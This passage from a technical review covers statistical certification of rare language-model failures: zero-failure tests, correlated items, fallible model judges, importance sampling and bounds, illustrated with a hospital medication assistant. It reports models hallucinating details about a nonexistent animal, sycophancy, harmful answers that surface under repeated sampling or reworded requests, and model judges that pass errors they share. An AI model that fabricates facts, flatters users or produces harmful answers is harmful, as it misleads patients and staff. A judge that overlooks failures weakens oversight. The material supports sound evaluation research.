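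These simulations used at most a few hundred items, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for tests with thousands. For rare failures, however, the approximation's accuracy depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of trials. An assistant exactly at the hospital's limit gives an average of three false answers in 29,956. It gives none in 5% of such tests and one in another 15%. In both cases the one-sided normal bound falls below 1 in 10,000, so the assistant passes 20% of the time instead of 5%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) nevertheless uses a normal interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), to plan the number of AI test cases. This formula also gives a margin of zero after a test with no failures.

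For a certificate, the extra width of Clopper–Pearson intervals is worth having because it keeps the chance of passing an assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit at or below 5%. With a one-sided Wilson bound, an assistant could pass after about 27,050 correct answers, and one with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass 6.7% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide and prefer Wilson or Bayesian ones. Bayesian results depend on a prior, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that supposedly neutral priors can conflict when no failures have occurred.

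### Related questions count for less

All the counts so far depend on conditions that testers can easily overlook. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give nearly the same numbers of trials for industrial safety software, but warn engineers against applying them mechanically. The trials must be independent, the failure probability must stay constant, future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, and testers must detect every failure.

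Language-model tests often violate independence by asking several versions of one question. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of questions in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. When failures are rare, ρ is almost equal to the chance that a second question in a group fails, given that the first has. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 290.

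Suppose the hospital writes about 3,000 questions and asks each in ten wordings. It can take a value for ρ from the Llama model that Simhi and colleagues tested. Of the questions on which that model made a highly certain error in at least one of two settings, 27% had such an error in both. If the two settings produced equally many of these errors, a question that failed in one had roughly a 40% chance of failing in the other. With ρ = 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the 30,000 answers provide about as much information as 6,500 independent ones. A test with no failures would then support a limit of about 1 in 2,200. If all ten wordings of a question always succeeded or failed together, it would support a limit of only 1 in 1,000.

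The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur advises against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula. The alternative is a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. For ten wordings and ρ = 0.4, the hospital needs about 138,000 correct answers according to the design effect and about 85,000 according to the beta-binomial model. The estimates differ because the design effect describes how much the number of failures varies, while the result of a test with no failures depends only on the chance of seeing none. By either method, asking each question in only one wording requires far fewer correct answers.

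Researchers have found large effects in real tests:

- Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted error was 3.05 times as large, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. On another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.
- *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested models on strategic games, with repeated trials that shared a prompt and a history. Resampling whole groups instead of single trials made the intervals for individual models wider by a median factor of 4.1.
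- In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), one set of results without any failures covered 25 programming tasks. The upper limit is 4.95% of results if the results are independent, but 11.29% of tasks if only the tasks are.

Running the same question again has a similar drawback, because it measures how much the model's answers vary on that question but not how it performs on others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate these two sources of variation. Models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their results varied more between questions on one task and more between runs of the same question on the other. Repeated runs are more useful for the second kind of task. For the hospital, new questions are the safer choice, since a fault in one drug entry affects every run of the questions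 that depend on it.

Evaluators also need to state what they count as a trial. Kaur cites a disclosure for Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users experience.

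Drawing questions one at a time at random from a full year's log avoids the grouping problem because each draw is independent, even if many staff asked nearly the same thing. The problem remains if the test uses every question from one week, since a drug shortage that week could make most of the test questions about one topic.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe another source of dependence. A system can receive a series of similar inputs and fail on all of them, so its failures cluster. In some of their scenarios, an assessor who doubts independence should be less confident after a test with no failures than after one with a few. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence against strong dependence, while a test with no failures does not rule it out.

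### Repeated looks, retests and choosing the best version

The 5% limit also assumes that testers run one test and apply a rule fixed in advance. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) that if testers choose the number of trials or the rule for passing after seeing results, the combined procedure needs its own calculation.

Suppose the hospital plans a zero-failure test, finds one false answer, and decides to continue to 47,400 answers with one failure allowed. Each plan is valid by itself, but together they give an assistant at the limit two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. If the hospital is willing to extend the test again, to 63,000 answers with two failures allowed, that chance rises to about 9.4%. The hospital can safely stop a zero-failure test at the first false answer, because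 the assistant has already failed.

Testers who want to look at results as they arrive can use methods such as e-processes, running measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the tester stops. In its experiments, *CELEUS* (2026) used e-processes to recalculate the interval after each round and stopped testing once the interval was 5 percentage points wide. On every dataset, fewer than 5% of the final intervals missed the true value. An interval that wide is no use for the hospital's target because it is 500 times the limit.

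In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) note that developers of this software usually have to remove every fault they find, so a failure during testing leads to a new version, which then has to be retested. Repeating the old questions proves little, because the developer has just corrected the answer that failed. Fresh questions avoid that problem, but each new test is another chance to pass by luck. If the fixes make no difference, an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

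The hospital can keep the total risk at 5% by dividing it among the attempts in advance. It might allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each test after that. The first test then needs about 36,900 correct answers and the second about 43,800. This modest amount of extra testing lets the hospital try again after a failed test.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests ten versions and reports only the best. If all ten are exactly at the limit and each has its own test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Reducing each version's chance of passing to 0.5% brings the combined chance back to at most 5%, but each version then needs about 53,000 correct answers.

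Reusing one set of questions for all ten versions can also work, but only if the developer learns very little from it. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that repeatedly improve themselves, cites a case in which selecting among many candidates produced scores 5 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection data than on separate test data. Its guarantee for reused questions requires that whoever proposes new versions sees only whether each earlier one was accepted. A developer who sees which answers were false can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. The guarantee also uses a Hoeffding-type margin, which requires far more questions than the zero-failure test with a 0.5% risk per version. A margin of 1 in 10,000 would take about 420 million questions for a single category, with ten versions tested one at a time and the question set replaced after the first acceptance.

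Separate claims about different kinds of question need the same correction. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) stresses that several 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all of them are true. To show with 95% overall confidence that the assistant meets the limit in each of ten drug groups, the hospital needs about 53,000 correct answers in every group. The total of 530,000 is about eight months of the assistant's confident answers.

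## Errors in judging which answers are false

The trial counts so far assume that testers know which answers are false. In practice they rely on an oracle, the procedure that judges each answer, so a certificate bounds the rate at which the oracle marks answers as false. The true failure rate can be higher or lower, and a longer test does not remove the difference. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe how this problem came to limit claims about safety-critical software. Once fast, cheap computers made very long tests feasible, doubts about the oracle's trustworthiness became more important than the number of trials.

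### Misses and false alarms

An oracle can miss a false answer or raise a false alarm about a correct one. Sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it flags an answer that is false. Specificity, Sp, is the probability that it passes an answer that is correct. If a share p of the answers is false, the oracle correctly flags p·Se of all answers. The other 1 − p are correct, and it wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. The rate that testers observe is the sum:

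observed rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the hospital uses a model judge, a language model that serves as the oracle, with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It judges 30,000 confident answers from an assistant whose failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. The expected counts are:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Correct answers | 30 | 29,967 | 29,997 |

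The judge flags about 32 answers, or 1 in 930, which is nearly eleven times the true rate. It would still flag about 30 if the assistant never made a mistake. The difference of 2.4 is smaller than the random variation in such a count, about 6, so we can tell almost nothing from the number of flags about whether the assistant meets its target.

False alarms can far outnumber real failures in commercial use too. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, runs 21 model judges, each checking for one kind of failure. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2,482 synthetic test cases, only 24 of the judges' 4,002 flags were real failures. The team rewrote the grading instructions, chose a judge model for each kind of failure, and in most cases ran the judge several times, flagging an answer only if every run failed it. That left 88 flags, 43 of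 them real. In an earlier incident, a supplier's update to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers had not become worse. A certificate that relies on a model judge therefore has to name the judge's version as well as the system's.

### Expert review and random audits

A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each flagged answer can check all 32 in under three hours. This removes the false alarms, provided the pharmacist makes no mistakes, but the misses remain because nobody checks the answers the judge passed. The detected error rate is then p·Se. With 80% sensitivity, an assistant that is wrong once in 8,000 answers has a detected rate of 1 in 10,000, so a clean test of 29,956 answers supports a limit of only 1 in 8,000.

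If the hospital knew that the sensitivity was 80%, it could compensate by testing about 37,400 confident answers. To measure sensitivity, it can plant known errors among the answers and count how many the judge flags. Fourteen planted errors, all caught, show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 80%. (The hospital would then have to divide its 5% risk of a wrong conclusion between this estimate and the main test.)

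The weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. MagicSchool's judges caught every severe failure the team had constructed, with 12 to 79 failures per judge. Even for such failures, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%, and Rohlfs and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to milder or borderline failures. Similarly, a judge that catches a planted tenfold overdose may pass a dose that is right for most patients but too high for one with weak kidneys.

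The pharmacist can avoid this assumption by checking a random sample of the answers the judge passed. If none is false, the upper bound on the rate of misses is the same as the bound on the failure rate from a test of that size with no failures. Checking 3,000 answers takes 250 hours and, if none is false, bounds the rate of misses at about 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes as many checks as the original test, so the judge saves no work if the hospital wants to reach its target without assuming anything about sensitivity.

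A smaller audit is still likely to expose a bad judge. If 1 in 300 of the answers the judge passes is false, an audit of 1,000 has a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the judge performs as in the example, with 0.6 misses per 30,000 answers, the same audit has only a 2% chance of finding one.

### A certificate checked against two oracles and two experts

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much a certificate can depend on its oracle. The researchers tested text-to-SQL models, which turn a plain-language question into a database query. A wrong query usually returns an ordinary-looking table, so the user sees no sign of the error. The researchers preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before they generated the data.

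The researchers gave four models the same 508 questions about 19 databases. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped queries that returned the same result, answered with one from the largest group, and used that group's share of the queries as its confidence score. The researchers then used a conformal procedure, which uses labelled examples to set the score needed to release an answer, with the goal of keeping wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions asked. They set this threshold on half of the questions and measured the errors on the other half, over 200 random splits.

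Both oracles compared the model's query with a reference query from the benchmark. The first ran the two queries on the single database supplied with the benchmark and accepted the answer if the results matched. This is current practice, but queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence. The second also ran them on 24 to 59 further versions of each database, filled with different data, and required a match on every one. In a pilot, the researchers made small changes to reference queries and kept the 832 altered queries whose results differed from the original's on at least one version. The first oracle accepted 7% of them.

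The next table shows certificates that the researchers calibrated with the single database. Each figure is the share of all questions that the system answered wrongly, as judged by the named oracle.

| Model | Single database | Test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.81% | 20.04% |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 9.97% | 18.05% |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.48% | 18.99% |
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B | 9.84% | 12.95% |

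Every certificate's guarantee held under the lenient oracle but failed under the strict one. The gap ranged from 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points, including in tests where the two halves of the questions came from different databases. A second preregistered comparison gave a weaker result, because using the suite for both grouping and calibration lowered the suite-judged error rate by more than the required 3 points for three models but not for XiYan.

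The strict oracle was often wrong as well. An AI reviewer examined all 2,779 answers the suite had rejected. It attributed only 35% of the rejections to a real error in the model's query, and most of the rest to ambiguous questions, unrealistic test data or faulty reference queries. One reference query searched for a student called "timmothy" in a database that stores "Timmothy", so it found nothing, while the model's query found the right phone number. Two SQL experts then checked reference queries without seeing the AI's labels. They found faults in 40 of the 73 the AI had flagged, and in 8 of 40 it had examined but not flagged. The researchers estimate that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query.

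Two other experts judged 1,028 answers from two of the models. They had to run each query and did not know what either oracle had decided. By their verdicts, the certificates set at 10% had error rates of 20.0% for XiYan and 17.2% for Kwai-32B. On the same run, the suite's error rates were 13.0% and 20.3%, too low for XiYan and too high for Kwai-32B.

The experts rejected 17.7% of the XiYan answers that the suite had accepted and 36.8% of those it had rejected. Based on the underlying counts, the suite rejected about 21 of the 93 XiYan answers that the experts called wrong, a sensitivity of 23%. For Kwai-32B, it rejected about 41 of 94, or 44%. At a sensitivity of 23%, a certificate for an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would support a true rate of only about 1 in 2,300.

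This last comparison was not preregistered, and it covers one run of two models on one benchmark. Some verdicts were unclear, but Liu and colleagues tried nine ways of handling them, and the experts' error rate was always 6 to 12 points above the rate reported in the certificate.

The hospital's answer key could cause the same problem. If a reference answer gives last year's dose limit, the oracle will flag assistants that use the new limit and pass those that repeat the old one.

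### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Testers who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, by solving the formula for the observed rate:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the hospital's judge, this gives (0.00108 − 0.001)/0.799, or 1 in 10,000, which is the correct rate. But testers have to estimate Se and Sp from answers that experts have labelled. If they estimate the specificity at 99.92% instead of 99.9%, the corrected failure rate is about 1 in 2,900. If they estimate it at 99.88%, the corrected rate is negative.

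Real calibration sets are far too small for such precision. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three false alarms in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate between about 0.7% and 9%. That may be precise enough for estimating something common, but even 0.7% is 70 times the hospital's limit.

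*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, whose Se + Sp − 1 is small, because the formula divides by that quantity. For the SQL test suite on XiYan's answers, Se + Sp − 1 is about 0.13, so the correction would multiply any error in the numerator by more than seven.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than experts alone, for the same number of expert labels. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half of the answers are false, and it disappears as false answers become rare. By their formula, an estimate from the hospital's judge would have about 16 times the variance of one from a direct expert test, even if the judge assessed an unlimited number of answers. Almost all the extra variance comes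 from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

Having a pharmacist review every flag removes that uncertainty, but the correction still depends on the judge's sensitivity. A random sample of 30,000 answers contains only about three false ones from which to estimate it. If the judge flags nothing, the correction fails, because the formula gives a failure rate of zero for any sensitivity, provided there are no false alarms.

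Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic check that decided whether conversations passed flagged none of 100, while people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the company had never connected the judge's assessments to the pass-or-fail decision. Testers should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole checking process, not just of the model judge.

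Prediction-powered inference instead starts with the failure rate implied by the judge's verdicts on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between the experts' verdicts and the judge's on a smaller set that both have labelled. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets, so that a poor judge does little harm. At the hospital's failure rate, using a judge only slightly reduces the number of expert labels needed. With the best weight and unlimited judged answers, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For the hospital's judge this is about 0.06, so it would save about 6% of the expert labels.

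A better formula can't do much about this. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than half. The hospital's judge seems to be in this position, since it is right about 99.9% of the time and an assistant at the limit is right 99.99% of the time.

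*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test aimed directly at certification. Testers convert the acceptable failure rate into the rate the judge should report for a system that fails exactly that often, then subtract a margin for uncertainty about the judge. The system passes only if its judged failure rate is below the result. In simulations with a failure limit of 25%, 100 expert labels and 10,000 judged answers, the test did better than the expert labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still.

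At the hospital's limit, the same test would have to distinguish a judged rate of 0.00108 from the 0.00100 expected of a perfect assistant. With 30,000 expert-labelled correct answers, the margin for the false-alarm rate alone is 0.00030, nearly four times the gap between the two. The test's error guarantee also weakens when the labelled set contains few real failures, and the test relies on normal approximations that Feng and colleagues say may lose precision when failures are rare.

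### Errors that the assistant and the judge share

A judge is least useful when it makes the same errors as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

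The researchers then used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company.

Suppose the hospital's judge answers each question itself and compares its answer with the assistant's. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the assistant gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge will pass 30% of the assistant's errors. Planted errors would not reveal this, since the judge has no particular tendency to share them. A sensitivity figure from tests on another company's model would not reveal it either. Kim and colleagues therefore advise testers to calibrate every pair of model and judge against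 known correct answers.

Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three leading models from different companies, each 91–93% accurate as a judge, all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using another kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the language models it tested repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors.

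A confidence score can also share errors with the oracle used to evaluate it. In the SQL study, each score that depended on grouping queries looked better when the oracle that had formed the groups also graded the answers. Using the suite to form the groups appeared to improve XiYan's score by 8.3 points of AUROC (the measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones) when the suite also graded the answers. When the experts graded them, the improvement was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. For Kwai-32B, most of the apparent improvement remained when the experts graded the answers.

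### Questions on which experts disagree

Experts sometimes disagree about which answers are false. The two who judged the SQL answers disagreed on 2.1% of them, which is about 200 times the hospital's limit. Some questions have no single right answer, and the experts who examined the reference queries called 31 of 153 questions underspecified.

Most correction methods do not address this problem. Lee and colleagues assume that experts agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule, and Feng and colleagues leave disagreement to future work. The choice of rule can decide whether an assistant passes. Suppose two pharmacists check 29,956 confident answers and agree that all but five are correct, but disagree about those five. If the hospital counts the five as correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 in 10,000 and the assistant passes. If it counts them as false, the bound is about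 1 in 2,850 and the assistant fails. The hospital therefore has to choose the rule before the test and state it in the certificate.

It can also reduce disputes by telling the assistant to refer underspecified questions to the pharmacist. A confident answer to such a question then counts as a failure, whichever reading it fits. The pharmacists no longer need to agree on the right reading, though they still need to agree on which questions are underspecified.

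## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Even with an oracle that never errs, showing that the assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checked answers. Testers need fewer if they deliberately make failures more common and then correct for it. This usually produces an estimate, which can be badly wrong without any sign that it is. A few methods give bounds instead, but they either cover one question at a time or depend on a good simulator.

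### Importance sampling

The standard method is importance sampling. Testers draw cases from an altered distribution in which failures are common. They give each failure a weight, called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that case in real use divided by its probability in the test. They then add up the weights and divide by the number of trials:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

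Here p(x) is the probability of case x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and h(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. If a case is fifty times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts as a fiftieth of a failure. Over many repeated tests, the average estimate equals the true rate.

Take the earlier example in which 1% of the assistant's confident answers concern rarely used drugs. One in 100 of those answers is false, compared with 1 in 50,000 for common drugs, and the overall rate is about 1 in 8,300. Suppose testers check 10,000 answers, half of them about rare drugs:

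| | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Expected false answers | Expected weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common drugs | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.1 | 0.198 |
| Rare drugs | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1.000 |

The weighted total is 1.198. Dividing it by 10,000 gives the correct rate, 1 in 8,300. An ordinary random test of the same size would contain about one false answer on average, and 30% of such tests would contain none.

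The estimate still varies from test to test. About nine in ten tests contain no false answer about a common drug, and their estimates are close to 1 in 10,000. Most of the others contain one such answer, which counts as much as 99 false answers about rare drugs and raises the estimate to about 1 in 3,400.

### Large weights and missed failures

The estimate becomes much worse if testers overlook a kind of failure. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers is about a child's dose, and 20% of those are false. These errors raise the true failure rate to about 1 in 3,100. Suppose also that the testers' altered distribution includes a question about a child's dose only once in 100,000 draws, so each such question has a weight of 100.

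A test of 10,000 answers then has only a 2% chance of including a false answer about a child. The other 98% of tests give an estimate of around 1 in 8,300 and miss more than 60% of the failures. The testers would see about 50 false answers with small, equal weights and couldn't tell from the results that anything was wrong. In the remaining 2%, a single false answer about a child adds 100/10,000, or 1 in 100, to the estimate and makes it about 30 times too high. The average over many tests is still correct, but the hospital runs only one. If the altered distribution leaves out children's questions entirely, even the average is too low.

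*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the altered distribution produces plenty of failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a more obvious version, in which testers using importance sampling to look for inputs that trigger a very rare output often find none, so their estimate is zero.

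A common safeguard is to draw some of the test cases from real use. If a share α comes from the altered distribution and the rest from real use, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With an even split, the maximum weight is 2, and the test has about a 64% chance of including a false answer about a child. But the half drawn from real use is an ordinary random test, which can easily miss even rarer failures.

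### Invented facts and flattery in two small models

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers can also keep the question fixed and alter the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They weight each answer by the probability that the original model writes that exact text, divided by the probability that the altered copy does. Each probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's successive tokens.

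Suppose the original gives a particular false answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered copy gives it once in 10. Each false answer from the copy is then given a weight of 0.001, the ratio of the two rates. In 500 runs, the copy gives the false answer about 50 times, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 runs of the original, testers would probably not have seen the false answer at all.

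The altered copy has to fail often but stay close to the original, because a very different model gives uneven weights. The researchers tried a range of settings on some of the questions and chose the one that best matched the failures the original model would produce.

They estimated rates of hallucination and of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy. For each behaviour, they asked two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 20 leading questions. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist. Llama replied in one run that it could find no information, but in another it gave the animal a Latin name and said it lived in the Indo-Pacific. A larger model judged whether each answer showed the behaviour and whether it was coherent.

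Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 answers per question. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rarest. It therefore helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models. Across all their tests, they report that importance sampling matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also report estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, but for harmful answers to harmful requests.

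The tests on harmful requests also show that a single run can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 requests, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Some of these may be false alarms by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in 63% of sets of 10,000 harmless answers.

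Direct counts can't check the lowest estimates. If 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers left requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison, but some of their estimates are far below that range, including one of 5 in a trillion.

A failure rate estimated for one wording of a question may not apply to another. The researchers had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, and the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request to Phi-4 raised the estimate from about 1 in a million to 19%.

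Precise estimates for individual questions cannot replace a large random sample of different questions, and neither can repeated runs of one question. Angell and colleagues chose questions likely to cause failures because a typical harmless question has a negligible chance of getting a hallucinated or sycophantic answer. They used their estimates for harmful requests to forecast the worst case among unseen ones, but left ordinary questions from real users to future work.

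### Measuring whether fine-tuning helped

Developers often try to make a failure rarer by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. If the failure was already rare, a test of ordinary size can't show whether this worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a small programming task. The model Qwen3-8B must write one line of code that compares two secret tokens, such as passwords. A plain equality test is insecure because an attacker may be able to learn about the secret from how long the test takes, so the secure version takes the same time whether or not the tokens match. The researchers fine-tuned the model on secure examples and used a program to detect insecure answers.

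In 2,000 runs, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned model produced an insecure answer, which puts the 95% upper bound on each model's failure rate at about 1 in 670. Given these results, fine-tuning could have lowered the failure rate, raised it or left it unchanged. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs will produce no insecure answers in 2,000 runs 82% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 will do so 98% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes the two. The 95% intervals for the original and fine-tuned models stopped overlapping only after a few hundred thousand runs.

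ALE reaches an estimate with far fewer runs in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** The method compares the token probabilities of the two models and reverses the change that fine-tuning made. On the resulting scale, the fine-tuned model is at −1 and the original at 0. Higher values continue in the same direction, and failures become more common.
2. **Locate.** A scan of unchecked answers finds a point where failures are frequent but the failure rate is not yet levelling off near 100%.
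3. **Estimate.** Testers check one batch of answers at that point. The batch gives a failure rate, and the token probabilities of its failures show how quickly the rate is changing. The method then extends this trend back to 0 and −1, assuming that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line.

In the password example, the researchers checked 1,024 answers at 4.5 on the scale and found 124 failures, a rate of 12.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that each step down the scale cuts the rate to a fifth. The original model's rate is then 0.121/5^4.5, or about 1 in 11,500, and the fine-tuned model's is 0.121/5^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000. Over this distance, small errors in the trend change the estimate a lot. If each step cuts the rate to a sixth instead, the fine-tuned model's rate is about 1 in 157,000.

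The researchers compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 were within a factor of three. That is accurate enough to show large improvements but too rough to certify a system whose failure rate is close to the limit. If an estimate of 1 in 20,000 is three times too low, the true rate is about 1 in 6,700, which is above the hospital's limit. The largest underestimate among the longer programming tasks was about eightfold, with an estimate of roughly 1 in 100,000 for a model whose counted rate was 1 in 12,500. Each direct count included at least five failures, so the comparison did not test rates too low to produce that many.

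The same batch of answers can also give an importance-sampling estimate, which does not require a straight line. It worked well on short expressions, where each failure takes a single form. On some longer functions, the amplified model rarely produced the kinds of failure that the real model did. For one task with a true failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high.

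In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues amplified the failures beyond ALE's recommended point. Two steps beyond it, one answer accounted for 99.1% of the importance-sampling estimate for one task. At three steps, that answer did not appear in the batch, and the estimate was 283 times too low. The median error over all tasks was still only a factor of 1.33. A method with a small typical error can therefore be badly wrong about the system a hospital wants to certify.

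The study also has an oracle problem. One task required a function to read a file safely, and a test checked that it rejected a malicious file. In two of the direct counts, every failure came from a function that used the safe file reader but mishandled the resulting error, so it failed the test without showing the security flaw the test was meant to detect. ALE's estimate for one of those counts was only 14% too low, but it was an estimate of how often the test rejected an answer, not of how often an answer had the flaw.

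All of this evidence comes from a single 8-billion-parameter model with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. ALE also needs a fine-tuning change that affects the failure in question. A developer who had trained the medication assistant to stop making a particular dosing error could try ALE, but the method would not find errors that nobody had thought to train against.

### Proven bounds for a single question

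Importance sampling and ALE give estimates with no guarantee. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for their estimates, but warn that the intervals cannot account for kinds of failure missing from the batch. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this weakness by calculating a lower bound that holds with certainty for a given prompt and oracle.

The method treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The method searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. This total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because finding more harmful answers can only increase it. The method uses the model's internal activations to choose promising branches, and a poor choice makes the bound weaker but still valid.

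In one experiment with a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of zero to 4.9% for their probability. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search gave a proven lower bound of 6 in 10 million. A lower bound of this kind can justify rejecting a system. If the hospital could prove that the assistant gives a false answer to some question at least 1% of the time, it could reject the assistant without sampling that question further. But a low bound cannot justify certifying a system, since most of the tree remains unexplored.

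The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. This is reasonable for dangerous instructions but less so for false statements, because an answer may begin with the wrong dose and the next sentence may correct it.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also calculates an upper bound, and its oracle can judge complete answers. At any point in the search, every part of the tree is acceptable, unacceptable or unresolved, and the three probabilities add up to 1. If, for one medication question, correct answers account for 97% of the probability, false answers for 0.5% and unresolved branches for 2.5%, the chance of a false answer must be between 0.5% and 3%. BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order resolves all branches above a chosen probability in fewer steps.

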